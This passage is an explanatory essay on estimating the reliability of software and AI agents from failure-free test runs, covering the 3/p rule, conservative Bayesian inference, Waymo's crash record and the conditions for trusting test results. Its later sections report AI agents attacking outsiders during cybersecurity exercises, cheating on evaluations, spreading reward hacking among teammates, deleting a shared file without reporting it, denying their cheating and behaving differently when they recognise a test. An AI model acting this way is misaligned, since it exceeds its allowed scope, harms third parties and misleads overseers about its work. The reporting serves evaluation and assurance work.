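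The system must also identify which situation it is in. If it assigns a probability of 80% to clear weather and 20% to fog, CUBICS counts a missed pedestrian as 0.8 of a failure for clear weather and 0.2 for fog. Herd and colleagues tested the effect of wrong labels by moving results from clear days into other categories. A few mislabelled results visibly raised the estimate for fog at dawn, because there was little real evidence to outweigh them. The estimate for snowy nights, which had more data, moved less.

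## How much operation without failure supports a reliability claim

Confidence in individual actions helps staff choose which refunds to check. To stop checking, the airline needs confidence in a claim about the agent's general performance, such as "it gets fewer than one request in a thousand wrong". The most direct evidence for such a claim is a long run of requests without a failure. The required length of the run depends mainly on how low the claimed failure rate is, but also on what the airline already had reason to believe.

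### The 3/p rule

To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below *p*, testers need a run of *n* independent demands so long that an agent with failure rate *p* would get through it at most 5% of the time. By the reliability formula, this means

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*.

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*. For 99% confidence, the rule becomes 4.6/*p*. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces a table of the same figures, in rounded form, from IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems.

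| Claimed failure rate | Demands without failure (95% confidence) | Time at 10,000 requests a month |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100 | 299 | Under a day |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 9 days |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 3 months |
| Below 1 in 1,000,000 | 2,995,731 | 25 years |

The 95% means that if the failure rate were above the claimed limit, a run this long would have had at most a 5% chance of finishing without a failure. It is not the probability that the claim is true.

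Suppose the airline tests 100 candidate agents. Ten of them fail once in 100,000 requests, and the other 90 fail very slightly more often than once in 1,000. On average, 9.7 of the good agents and 4.5 of the others will get through 2,995 requests without a failure, so only 68% of the agents that pass satisfy the claim. If only one of the 100 were good, 16% would. These percentages are Bayesian probabilities, calculated by combining the test result with what was known beforehand, in this case the mix of candidates. The classical 95% is the same in both cases because its calculation doesn't use the mix.

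The two kinds of confidence nearly agree if the airline starts by treating every failure rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, as the beta score does. The airline then needs 2,994 requests, one fewer than the classical test. But that assumption gives the agent only a 0.1% chance of meeting the claim before testing, and few people who had chosen an agent carefully would accept so low a chance.

Requiring no failures in 2,995 requests also rejects some good agents. If the claim is at most one failure in 1,000 requests, an agent that fails once in 10,000 has a tenth of the claimed failure rate, but it still has a 26% chance of failing at least once during the test. Testers can allow for this by planning a longer test, with about 4,740 requests if they permit one failure or about 6,300 if they permit two. They have to choose the test in advance. If they start with the short test and extend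 it to 4,740 requests only after seeing a failure, an agent whose failure rate is just above one in 1,000 has two ways to pass, and its chance of passing rises from 5% to 7.6%.

### Debugging and very low failure rates

Observing a few thousand refunds is feasible, but some systems need far lower failure rates. Aviation regulators require critical aircraft systems to have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) concluded that no available method could show that complex software meets such a requirement before it enters service.

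Developers normally run the software, fix the fault that caused each failure, and run it again. Reliability growth models estimate the current failure rate from the lengthening gaps between failures. Littlewood and Strigini applied one to test data from a command-and-control system.

| Failures so far | Total test time | Estimated mean time to next failure | Test time divided by mean time to failure |
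|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,380 | 289 | 22 |
| 70 | 16,186 | 438 | 37 |
| 100 | 42,015 | 776 | 54 |
| 130 | 74,364 | 1,054 | 70 |

Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total test time grew almost twelvefold while the time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. If that trend continued, making the software ten times more reliable would take roughly eighty times as much testing. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up early. The remaining faults take longer to find, and removing each one improves reliability less. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

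A fix can also introduce a new fault, possibly a worse one. The only way to rule this out from behaviour alone is to run the repaired software for a long time without failure, so confidence in the fix also depends on how much evidence a failure-free run provides.

Littlewood and Strigini's answer takes the form of a prediction. Suppose the software has run for *t*₀ hours without failing, its failure rate λ is constant, and an observer with no prior knowledge treats all values of λ as equally likely. The chance of the clean run is e^(−λ*t*₀), so high values of λ become less credible as the run lengthens. Averaging over the values that remain gives

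chance of another *t* hours without failure = *t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

When *t* equals *t*₀, the chance is one half, so after any failure-free run, this observer gives even odds that the software will run for the same length of time again without failing.

The same formula works almost exactly for requests. After 3,000 clean requests, the refund agent has a 91% chance of handling the next 300 without failure, a 75% chance for the next 1,000 and a 10% chance for the next 27,000. An airline told that this record gives "95% confidence in fewer than one failure in a thousand" may expect better odds than these.

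An aircraft would have to run for a billion hours without failure, or about 114,000 years, to support a 50% chance of running another billion hours without failure. Strong prior beliefs shorten the test only by taking the place of the evidence it would have provided. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that someone who can test a system for only 1,000 hours, and wants to conclude that it has a 50% chance of surviving a million, must in effect already believe this before the test begins.

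Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, reached the same conclusion at about the same time in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Testers would wait an average of more than 1.1 million years to see one failure on a single copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. Reliability growth models did not make the testing time practical. When Butler and Finelli extrapolated the trends from six experimental programs, they found that exposing just the last fault that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

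Testing is more practical for systems that act rarely and that testers can run quickly. If a system acts once a month and a test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 16 days. An airline's refund agent is closer to this case than a flight controller is, because the airline can run many copies at once on separate requests. The airline still has to establish the correct outcome of every request.

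Littlewood and Strigini (2011) came to a similar view when they revisited their paper in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*. They observe that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, so the main doubts had moved to the test equipment and the method of judging results. For example, if the airline's checkers notice only half of the wrong refunds, a run of 2,995 requests with no detected failures supports a claim of one failure in 500, not one in 1,000.

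They also clarified that they had not proposed a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands, beyond which no claim about software is credible. Other writers had commonly misread them as doing so. What testers can establish depends on the system, the evidence available and how much testing they can pay for. Meanwhile, the requirements had become stricter. The protection system of a proposed British reactor needed a failure probability of one in a billion demands, a hundred times lower than for the Sizewell B reactor twenty years earlier.

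### Process records, redundancy and proof

If testing is too slow, developers might turn to other evidence, such as the record of the people and methods behind the software. Littlewood and Strigini treat each earlier product as a trial that either met its reliability target or did not. After *n* successes in *n* trials, an observer with no other knowledge should put the chance of another success at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), the same formula as the beta score. For a supplier with ten successes out of ten, that is about 92%, which leaves an 8% chance that the new product misses its target, and the formula doesn't limit how far it could miss. The calculation also assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and nobody has a good measure of similarity between pieces of software.

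Redundancy works well for hardware, but its benefit for software depends on whether the programs fail independently. Suppose three separately written programs each fail on one run in a million, and a voter takes the majority answer. The system then fails only when at least two programs fail on the same run. If their failures are independent, the chance of that is 3 × (10⁻⁶)², or three in a trillion. At one run per second, the chance of failure in an hour is about one in 100 million. Butler and Finelli point out that without independence, it could be anything from zero to about one in a hundred.

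Programs written by separate teams do not fail independently, partly because some inputs are hard for every team to handle. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of a program ran on a million inputs and failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Daniels and Tudor cite a later analysis of the same data in which voting among three versions cut failures by a factor of five to nine. Independent versions with the same average failure rate, 0.0007 per input, would have cut them by a factor of nearly 500.

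A short test also cannot establish that two versions of a program fail independently. Suppose each version fails once in 10,000 hours and both fail together once in 100,000. A year of testing has a 92% chance of showing no joint failure. Testers who then assumed independence would calculate a joint failure rate more than 300 times too low.

Mathematical proof avoids sampling, but it applies to a formal description of the software and its surroundings. A proof that the refund agent's payment program never pays more than the fare on record does not establish that the recorded fare is correct. The proof may also contain a mistake. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini noted that proof methods had improved, but nobody was collecting figures on how often a "proved" property turned out to be false.

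Combining all these kinds of evidence gives more confidence than any one of them alone. Littlewood and Strigini judge that this confidence still falls far short of the strictest requirements, often by several powers of ten.

Daniels and Tudor argue that software has no failure rate in the way a mechanical part does, because a given program always does the same thing in exactly the same circumstances. They would rely on evidence from development rather than on failure statistics. Defenders of the statistics reply that the circumstances vary unpredictably even if the program does not. This reply is convincing for a refund desk, where no one can predict which customer will write next. Littlewood and Strigini add that anyone who prefers good development practice to statistics still has to show that the practice makes accidents rare enough, which is a claim about probability.

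### Conservative Bayesian inference

A Bayesian calculation needs a prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every range of failure rates before the test. Few assessors can justify one in full, and when a test produces no failures, the details they invent may determine the result. Conservative Bayesian inference asks for much less. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, apply it to self-driving vehicles as follows:

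1. The developers aim for an engineering goal, a failure rate ε well below the rate *p* that the assessor needs to claim.
2. From evidence gathered before the test, the assessor states a confidence θ that the system meets the goal, and states nothing else about the failure rate except, if possible, a minimum.
3. Among all the prior distributions that fit this statement, the assessor uses the one that gives the least confidence in the claim after the test.

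When the test produces no failures, the worst prior is simple. It puts the whole of θ exactly at ε, because that is where a clean run is least likely among systems that meet the goal. It puts the remaining 1 − θ just above *p*, because that is where a clean run is most likely among systems for which the claim is false. Bayes' rule then gives

confidence in the claim = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − *p*)ⁿ].

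For 95% confidence, the odds in favour of the claim must reach 19 to 1, so

*n* = ln[19(1 − θ)/θ] / ln[(1 − ε)/(1 − *p*)].

Zhao and colleagues compare the result with a study by Kalra and Paddock (2016) of the RAND Corporation, which used the classical rule. In 2013, the US had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. Showing with 95% confidence that a self-driving car is at least as safe requires 3/*p*, or about 275 million, miles without a death. The table compares this with the conservative Bayesian figures for a goal a hundred times safer than human drivers, and includes the same calculation for a refund agent.

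| | Self-driving car | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed rate *p* | 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles | 1 failure in 1,000 requests |
| Engineering goal ε | A hundredth of that | 1 failure in 100,000 requests |
| Classical test | 275 million miles | 2,995 requests |
| Prior confidence 0.9 | 69 million miles | 755 requests |
| Prior confidence 0.1 | 476 million miles | 5,191 requests |

The method is therefore not always stricter than the classical test. For the refund agent, the two give the same result when prior confidence is a little under 50%.

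The required test length is very sensitive to prior confidence when that confidence is already high. Raising prior confidence from 0.90 to 0.94 cuts the refund test from 755 requests to 195, and at 0.95 no test is necessary because the assessor already has the confidence the test was meant to provide. An airline should therefore ask where a figure of 0.9 came from. Under the formula for process records, a prior confidence of 0.9 requires eight earlier agents that all met the goal. Showing through failure-free runs that each of them fails less than once in 100,000 requests would take about 2.4 million requests in total, and would shorten the new agent's test by about 2,240 requests.

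Zhao and colleagues suggest a source of confidence that is easier to obtain: a simple safety system that engineers can verify separately, such as one that stops the car. The airline could similarly put a small conventional program between the agent and the payment system to block any refund above the fare. That would justify high confidence that the airline won't overpay, but not that the agent won't wrongly refuse refunds.

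The method also cannot support any claim stricter than the goal. All of the assessor's confidence that the system meets the goal may lie in the possibility that it only just does, and no amount of operation without failure can rule that out.

In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) stress that the worst prior depends on the claim, so a prior that is conservative for one claim may not be for another. Suppose the airline starts with a prior confidence of 0.1, sees 5,191 requests without a failure, and wants the chance that the next request fails. With the prior from the table, that chance is about 1 in 17,000. The worst prior for this question gives about 1 in 4,500, so reusing the table's prior would make the airline almost four times too optimistic.

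### After one failure

Under the classical rule, a test plan that allows one death requires about 435 million miles, compared with 275 million for a plan that allows none. A failure increases the required mileage much more under conservative Bayesian inference.

If no failure has occurred, the least favourable case is a good system that only just meets the goal. After a failure, the least favourable case is a good system that almost never fails, because the failure is then very strong evidence that the system is not good. The result therefore depends on the lowest failure rate the assessor considers possible. Zhao and colleagues use one death in 10¹⁵ miles, because a tyre or an engine can fail catastrophically however good the software is. With that minimum and a prior confidence of 0.9, their formula requires about 1.56 billion miles if there has been one death, compared with 69 million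 if there have been none.

If the assessor assumes that the refund agent's failure rate is at least one in a million requests, the requirement rises from 755 requests to about 7,700. If the assumed minimum is one in a billion, it rises to about 14,600. If the assessor accepts that the agent might never fail, no number of later successes can restore the claim.

These figures result partly from how little the assessor has said about how often good systems fail. Evidence that they typically fail about as often as the goal allows, and not a million times less often, would make one failure reduce confidence much less. But the calculation does show a weakness in the short test. If an airline relies on its prior confidence to accept an agent after 755 requests, it has little other evidence to support that decision once the agent makes its first mistake.

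### Carrying evidence across a software update

A failure usually leads to a repair, and the repaired software is a new version. Daniels and Tudor take the strict view that any change restarts the test unless someone can justify keeping the old results. Under this rule, a test of software that changes every few weeks might never finish.

Zhao and colleagues' method lets an assessor count part of the old version's record toward the new version. The assessor states a further confidence φ that the new version is no worse than the old one, and the method again uses the worst prior that fits the stated confidences. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, just enough for the claim at a prior confidence of 0.9. The last column gives the equivalent for a refund agent that has handled 755 requests without failure.

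| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles without a death | Further requests without failure |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | None | None |
| 99% | About 19 million | About 206 |
| 80% | About 170 million | About 1,930 |

If the assessor has even 1% doubt that the new version is at least as good as the old one, the new version must drive more than a quarter of the miles in the original test. At 80% confidence, it needs more miles than the old version did, despite the clean record behind it. The old version's claim rested on 90% confidence that it met the engineering goal. For the new version, the assessor has only the comparison with the old one, and must allow a 20% chance that the old version was excellent and the new one falls just short of the claim. Miles driven by the old version can't rule this out, and a very long record makes it more credible by supporting the idea that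 the old version was exceptionally good. An assessor who could directly justify 90% confidence that the new version meets the engineering goal would need only 69 million miles.

The same calculation applies when unchanged software moves to a new city, where φ is the confidence that the new roads are no more dangerous for the software than the old ones.

For agents, φ is hard to justify. When a supplier replaces the underlying language model, a better average on public benchmarks does not establish that the new agent is no worse at refunds. Rabanser and colleagues found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on some measures. A figure of 99% is easier to justify when the only change is a correction to one line of the refund policy. An airline that handles 10,000 requests a month would collect even the evidence required at 80% in less than a week, so it can use the more sceptical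 figure. A car company cannot accumulate its 170 million miles so easily.

### Missing details in the log

A failure log may record that something went wrong without recording what. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, prove that using a cautious assessment method does not always compensate for this missing detail.

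Their example is a monitor that either lets a self-driving car carry out its planned movement or intervenes. It can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. As long as the monitor has not failed, the detail of the log makes no difference. Salako and Muhammad then suppose that it makes one mistake after about 900 billion correct decisions, and calculate how many more correct decisions would restore 95% confidence:

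- If the log gives only the number of failures, about 10 billion.
- If the log also gives the type, and the assessor can set a minimum rate for each type, about 10 trillion.
- If the log gives the type, but the assessor can set a minimum only for the two types combined, no number is enough.

All three calculations use the worst prior that fits the evidence, but the evidence differs. Someone who knows that the monitor missed a danger has to allow for the possibility that good monitors sometimes intervene needlessly but almost never miss a danger. If so, the miss is strong evidence that this monitor is not a good one. Someone who knows only that "a failure" occurred cannot take this into account and ends up too optimistic.

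When the log lacks the detail, Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the confidence for every possible combination of failure types and using the lowest. The airline can avoid the problem by recording from the start whether each wrong outcome was an undeserved payment or a wrongful refusal. The thousandfold gap comes from worst-case priors and illustrative settings, so the error with a typical log would probably be smaller. The direction of the error is a more useful finding than its size, because people tend to assume that a cautious method stays cautious when some data are missing.

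### Tests that are not independent

Every calculation so far has assumed that outcomes are independent for a given failure rate. Repeated runs of the steady agent on the same request break this assumption, as they did for the beta score. If 2,995 clean runs cover only 599 different requests, they support a claim of about one failure in 200, not one in 1,000.

The 3/*p* rule, which calls for about 3/*p* failure-free runs to give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below *p*, assumes that earlier runs don't affect later ones. Software that keeps information between runs can violate this assumption. Daniels and Tudor imagine a program with a counter that overflows on its 65,536th run. After 65,535 clean runs, the rule gives 95% confidence in a failure rate below about one in 22,000, but the next run is certain to fail. An agent that carries notes from case to case could have a similar fault,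 and running many fresh copies in parallel would not expose it.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, extend conservative Bayesian inference to include doubt about whether tests are independent. In their model, the chance of a failure can depend on whether the previous run failed. Their assessor starts with 75% confidence that the software fails at most once in 100,000 demands, and wants to claim fewer than one failure in 10,000. If the assessor is certain that the tests are independent, confidence rises with every success. If the assessor allows any chance that successes and failures come in streaks, confidence rises at first and then falls, even though the software never fails. This is because a very long run without failure raises the suspicion that the tests may all have been easy, or that the method of checking may not be able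 to detect a failure.

Confidence holds up better for software simple enough to have no faults. With 70% prior confidence that it has none, confidence in the reliability claim levels off during testing instead of falling. A 10% initial suspicion of streaks limits it to about 87.5%, however long the test runs. Reaching 95% requires an initial suspicion below about 4%.

In some of these cases, a few isolated failures leave the assessor more confident than a perfect record would, because they are evidence that results don't come in streaks. But each failure adds considerably to the number of tests required, and consecutive failures add more. The airline could get some of the same reassurance by adding a few deliberately wrong refunds to the results to see whether its checkers catch them.

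### What Waymo's record supports

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving taxi company, now has almost the mileage that the RAND study called for. In September 2026 it reported 271 million miles without a human driver and 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance (Loupia, 2026, *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*). Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) gives the reduction as a percentage. Together, the two figures imply about 185 injury crashes, compared with about 1,026 for human drivers. Chance variation in a count of that size would leave the reduction between roughly 79% and 85%, so the number of crashes is large enough to support the claim.

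Serious crashes are rarer, so chance affects the estimated reduction more. Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026) reports the latest figure. Waymo's previous release (2026) covered 220 million miles to the end of March and reported 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had, regardless of fault. The company's data page gives this as 47 fewer crashes, which implies about three where human drivers would have had 50. Even on a pessimistic reading, the reduction is at least 80%.

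Under the 3/*p* rule, the mileage needed doubles when the event becomes half as frequent. The table uses RAND's national rate for deaths and the human rates implied by Waymo's figures for injuries. In an earlier update, Waymo said it was driving more than 4 million miles a week.

| Claim: no worse than human drivers for | Human rate per million miles | Miles without such an event (95% confidence) | Time at 4 million miles a week |
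|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes with any injury | 3.8 | 0.8 million | Under 2 days |
| Crashes with a serious or fatal injury | 0.23 | 13 million | 3 weeks |
| Deaths | 0.011 | 275 million | 16 months |

Waymo's total is about 4 million miles short of the figure in the last row, but reaching that figure would not establish the claim about deaths. The published category combines deaths with serious injuries, and a single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, even if another driver had hit a stationary Waymo car. The human rate is also a poor match because RAND's figure covers every kind of American road, while Quartz (2026) reports that Waymo's cars travel only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance. The human death rate on those roads may be higher or lower than the national average.

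Independent work supports the general finding that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers, but not that this holds equally in every city. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety studied about 50 million of Waymo's miles and found 1.28 crashes per million, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) identifies Austin as the exception. Austin accounted for only 7% of the company's miles to March, so a poor result there would barely change the overall figure. Someone deciding whether to allow the cars in a new city would learn more from the differences between cities than from the overall figure.

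The total mileage also covers several software versions, since developers usually update self-driving cars while they gather miles. At Waymo's pace, a new version would drive the 13 million miles needed for serious injuries in three weeks. For deaths, driving the miles required in Zhao and colleagues' examples would take about five weeks if engineers were 99% sure that the update made nothing worse, and about ten months if they were 80% sure. A company that releases major updates more often than that will never have a long enough fatality record for the version on the road, so its claim about deaths will rest mostly on its reasons for believing that each update is safe.

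## When a test record is evidence about later use

Waymo's miles are evidence about how its cars perform on public roads because the cars drove them there. Most AI agents have no comparable record of real use when a company first decides whether to use them. They have test results, which support claims about real work only under certain conditions.

Suppose the refund agent has passed 2,995 test requests without a failure. The airline can conclude, with 95% confidence, that the agent will get fewer than one real request in a thousand wrong only if four premises hold:

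1. The test requests are a random sample of the operational profile, the mix of requests the agent will meet in use.
2. The people or programs that judge the results identify failures correctly.
3. The agent and its surroundings stay the same after the test.
4. The agent behaves the same way whether or not someone is testing it.

The 3/*p* rule depends on all four assumptions. If one is false, more testing only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

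### Do the tests resemble the work?

A test mix rarely matches the real mix exactly, but the airline can work out how much a known mismatch matters. If no kind of request is more than *M* times as common in use as it was in the test, and the agent fails equally often on each kind in both settings, then

failure rate in use ≤ *M* × failure rate in the test.

When a tour operator collapses and agency tickets rise from 10% of requests in the test to 70% in use, *M*, the largest ratio of any request type's share in use to its share in the test, is 7. A limit of one failure in 1,000 then weakens to about one in 140. If the airline starts selling package holidays, which the test didn't include, *M* is infinite and the test sets no limit on the failure rate.

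This calculation requires a list of the kinds of request and their frequencies. Rabanser and colleagues doubt that anyone can write such a list for today's AI agents. They argue that classical reliability depends on three things that are all ill-defined for agents:

- Failure is ambiguous, because an agent can reach the right outcome by an unsafe route, or produce an acceptable-looking outcome that breaks an unstated rule.
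- The operational profile is open-ended, because an agent may meet web pages, tools and instructions that nobody listed when designing it.
- The operating conditions are unspecified, because agents behave partly at random while the software, data and users around them keep changing.

They conclude that researchers should measure behaviour first and formalise later. They point out that software reliability engineering developed in that order, with engineers counting defects and estimating failure rates before mature models existed. They don't reject the classical approach, and they take the precision of aviation and industrial standards as a reason to eventually define failures and operating conditions for agents. They offer their own scores as a first step.

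The argument is convincing for a general assistant that browses the web but much weaker for an agent with one job. τ-bench, one of the two benchmarks in the study, gives the agent a fixed set of tools and a written policy, and compares the final state of a database with the correct one. Together these define most of what counts as a failure and most of the operating conditions. They don't supply the operational profile, but an airline has that in its log of past requests. Waymo's limit to mapped urban roads restricts the operating conditions in a similar way.

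Restricting the agent does not answer all of the researchers' objections. The final state of the database would not show that the agent had skipped an identity check, so the airline would have to count skipped checks as failures too. Customers can also type anything. If word spreads that a certain phrase produces undeserved refunds, people will use it more often, and a larger share of requests will be ones the agent handles badly. Rabanser and colleagues leave deliberate attacks out of their measurements, and a sample of last year's requests would also miss most such attacks.

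The restriction also has to be built into the system, because an agent may not stay within a scope that is only written down. The *Incident Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, describes a cybersecurity exercise that the institute ran 122 times with several models, with open internet access and some safety filters off. In ten runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. An airline that wants a closed domain should therefore give the refund agent no web browser, instead of telling it not to browse.

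People disagree about whether classical reliability applies to agents partly because they have different agents in mind. It can apply to a refund agent with fixed tools and a known stream of customers, but the resulting figure covers only that job.

### Does the test identify failures correctly?

Of the original 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, a widely used test, 24 contained errors such as wrong answer keys or ambiguous instructions. If the test had rejected correct solutions to all 24, a perfect agent would have scored only 52%.

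Rabanser and colleagues compared results on all 50 tasks with results on the 26 sound ones. Accuracy was significantly higher on the sound tasks for all agents, and safety and predictability improved for almost every agent. Consistency and robustness did not improve reliably, which makes sense because an agent that gives the same correct answer five times is consistent even if a faulty answer key marks it wrong each time. Finding the faulty keys therefore required reading the tasks, since repeating the test would never have exposed them.

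Test software can also cause failures. On GAIA, a general-assistant benchmark, the agents failed every task involving one type of spreadsheet because the test software lacked a component for opening it. Princeton researchers found this fault while auditing the software for ways to cheat. A company that had used the earlier results to choose between agents might have blamed the models for these failures.

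Where no answer key exists, testers often have another language model judge the results. Rabanser and colleagues did this for their safety scores, and they list it among the study's limitations. A judge can err by missing a failure or by flagging correct work. If it catches a share *s* of real failures and wrongly flags a share *e* of correct cases, and the true failure rate is *f*, then

share flagged = *s* × *f* + *e* × (1 − *f*).

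Suppose the refund agent gets 1% of 10,000 requests wrong, and the judge catches 80% of failures but wrongly flags 2% of correct refunds. It flags 278 cases, 198 of them false alarms. The airline can solve the formula for *f* and recover the true 1%, but only if it knows the judge's error rates precisely. When failures are rarer than the judge's mistakes, the result depends mostly on those rates. If the airline believed that the judge wrongly flags 2.5% of correct refunds instead of 2%, it would calculate a failure rate of about 0.4%.

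Having people confirm the cases a judge flags removes false alarms but doesn't find the cases it missed. NIST, the US standards institute, used an automated tool to look for cheating in old test records and had people confirm every successful case it reported, but it acknowledges that the tool may have missed some. To show that misses are rare, people must also check a random sample of the work that the judge passed. By the 3/*p* rule, about 300 such checks without an error would show that fewer than 1% of passed refunds are wrong, and about 3,000 would show that fewer than 0.1% are. An AI judge therefore saves the airline little labour on a strict claim unless the airline can measure the judge's misses another way, such as by planting wrong refunds that resemble real ones.

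### Do the agent and its surroundings stay the same?

An airline's software agent can change while its name and purpose stay the same. The supplier may replace the language model, or the airline may edit the instructions, move to a new booking system or revise its refund policy. How much an old test record counts as evidence about the new version depends on how confident the airline is that the new version is no worse. Recent tests show that behaviour can change drastically from one version to the next.

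The clearest figures come from *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a study of the AISI incident. The researchers built 100 simulated cybersecurity exercises, each with a stated target, and counted how often an agent tried to attack somebody outside the exercise. They also read the reasoning that the models wrote during the runs to find out why the other runs stopped short of an attack.

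| Model | Runs with an attempted attack on an outsider | Main reason in the runs that stopped short |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
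| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |

The rate rose with each of the three OpenAI models and fell from 60% to 0.3% between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1. A company that tested one version and relied on that result when accepting the next would have seriously overestimated or underestimated its agent's rate.

The right-hand column shows one reason a perfect record may not carry over. GPT-5.5 never attempted an attack, but mostly because of practical obstacles rather than a judgement that the attack was wrong. A more capable successor can get past such obstacles. Similarly, an upgraded refund agent could start making unauthorised payments if the old one avoided them only because it never worked out how to make them. Before relying on a clean record after an upgrade, the airline should find out whether the old agent refrained from misconduct or was unable to commit it.

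These are simulated exercises in a field where agents have orders to attack something, so the percentages are weak evidence of how an agent would handle refunds. The reason Anthropic's models improved is also uncertain, because the later ones were better at recognising the test.

An agent's behaviour can also change when only its surroundings change. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. The agents worked in teams and could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, and 34% still cheated when an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat. Among agents that had earlier seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated again even on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of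 those that had earlier seen an empty record.

An airline that tests its refund agent alone and then lets it read case notes left by other agents has made a similar change to the agent's surroundings. The experiments used tasks with automated checks, so the size of the effect at a refund desk is unknown. Still, a test of an agent working alone is weak evidence of how it will behave in a team.

Rabanser and colleagues recommend repeating tests at regular intervals, because performance can decline without anyone noticing. Suppose the airline runs the same 300 requests every week with an agent that normally fails on 1% of them, and investigates whenever it sees seven or more failures. It would have a false alarm in about 3% of weeks. If the failure rate tripled to 3%, it would have about an 80% chance of noticing in the first week. To detect a rise from 0.1% to 0.3% equally well, it would need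 about 3,000 requests a week. A fixed set of requests detects only changes in the agent and its tools, so the airline also has to watch live requests to notice changes in what customers ask for.

### Agents that cheat on tasks

A test can also mislead when the agent exploits it. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as reaching a goal through an action outside the task's scope or against its rules. The institute uses the word without assuming that the model means to deceive.

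Every model in the institute's analysis tried to cheat on some cybersecurity tasks. Common methods included searching the internet for solutions and attacking systems that were not part of the task. In one case, a setup mistake had made the task impossible. The agent kept trying and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's own test systems. It did no damage but set off a security alert.

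Successful cheating makes failures look like successes. If an agent passes 95% of its tests but got a fifth of those passes by finding the stored answer, it has demonstrated ability on only 76% of the tasks. UK AISI reviews its transcripts by hand to keep such cases out of its published results. Cheating also makes it less certain how the agent will behave in use, where there may be no stored answer but there are many other shortcuts. For example, a refund agent whose supplier rewards it for closing cases might close them without resolving them.

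Models differ widely in how often they cheat. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of the 20 models, at 0.8%. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the highest rate was 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario Faisal describes, an agent asked to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

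An average cheating rate of 0.8% could mean that an agent cheats rarely in all 25 scenarios, or that it cheats in one run in five of a single scenario and never in the other 24. Those two agents would need different precautions. The scenarios also don't represent any particular company's work, so the tracker is better suited to comparing models than to predicting how often one will cheat at a refund desk.

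Greater capability alone doesn't seem to stop models from cheating. UK AISI found no clear relationship between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat, and suspects that the details of training matter more. If so, developers can reduce cheating, and the low rates on Gray Swan's tracker suggest that some have.

Asking an agent afterwards whether it cheated is not a dependable check. Models in UK AISI's tests didn't consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half of the time. Reading their written reasoning helps more, but not enough. According to MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), one researcher found an explicit rationale in only 72% of cheating episodes. UK AISI often found no reasoning about the cheating. Opus 4.7, for instance, which controls how much reasoning it writes, rarely wrote any for the action in question.

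### Agents that recognise tests

An agent that can tell it is being tested may behave differently in real use. Dishonest sellers on eBay did something similar when they built up good ratings through honest sales of cheap items before cheating later buyers. An agent can behave this way without a plan if it learned during training to act differently in situations that look like tests.

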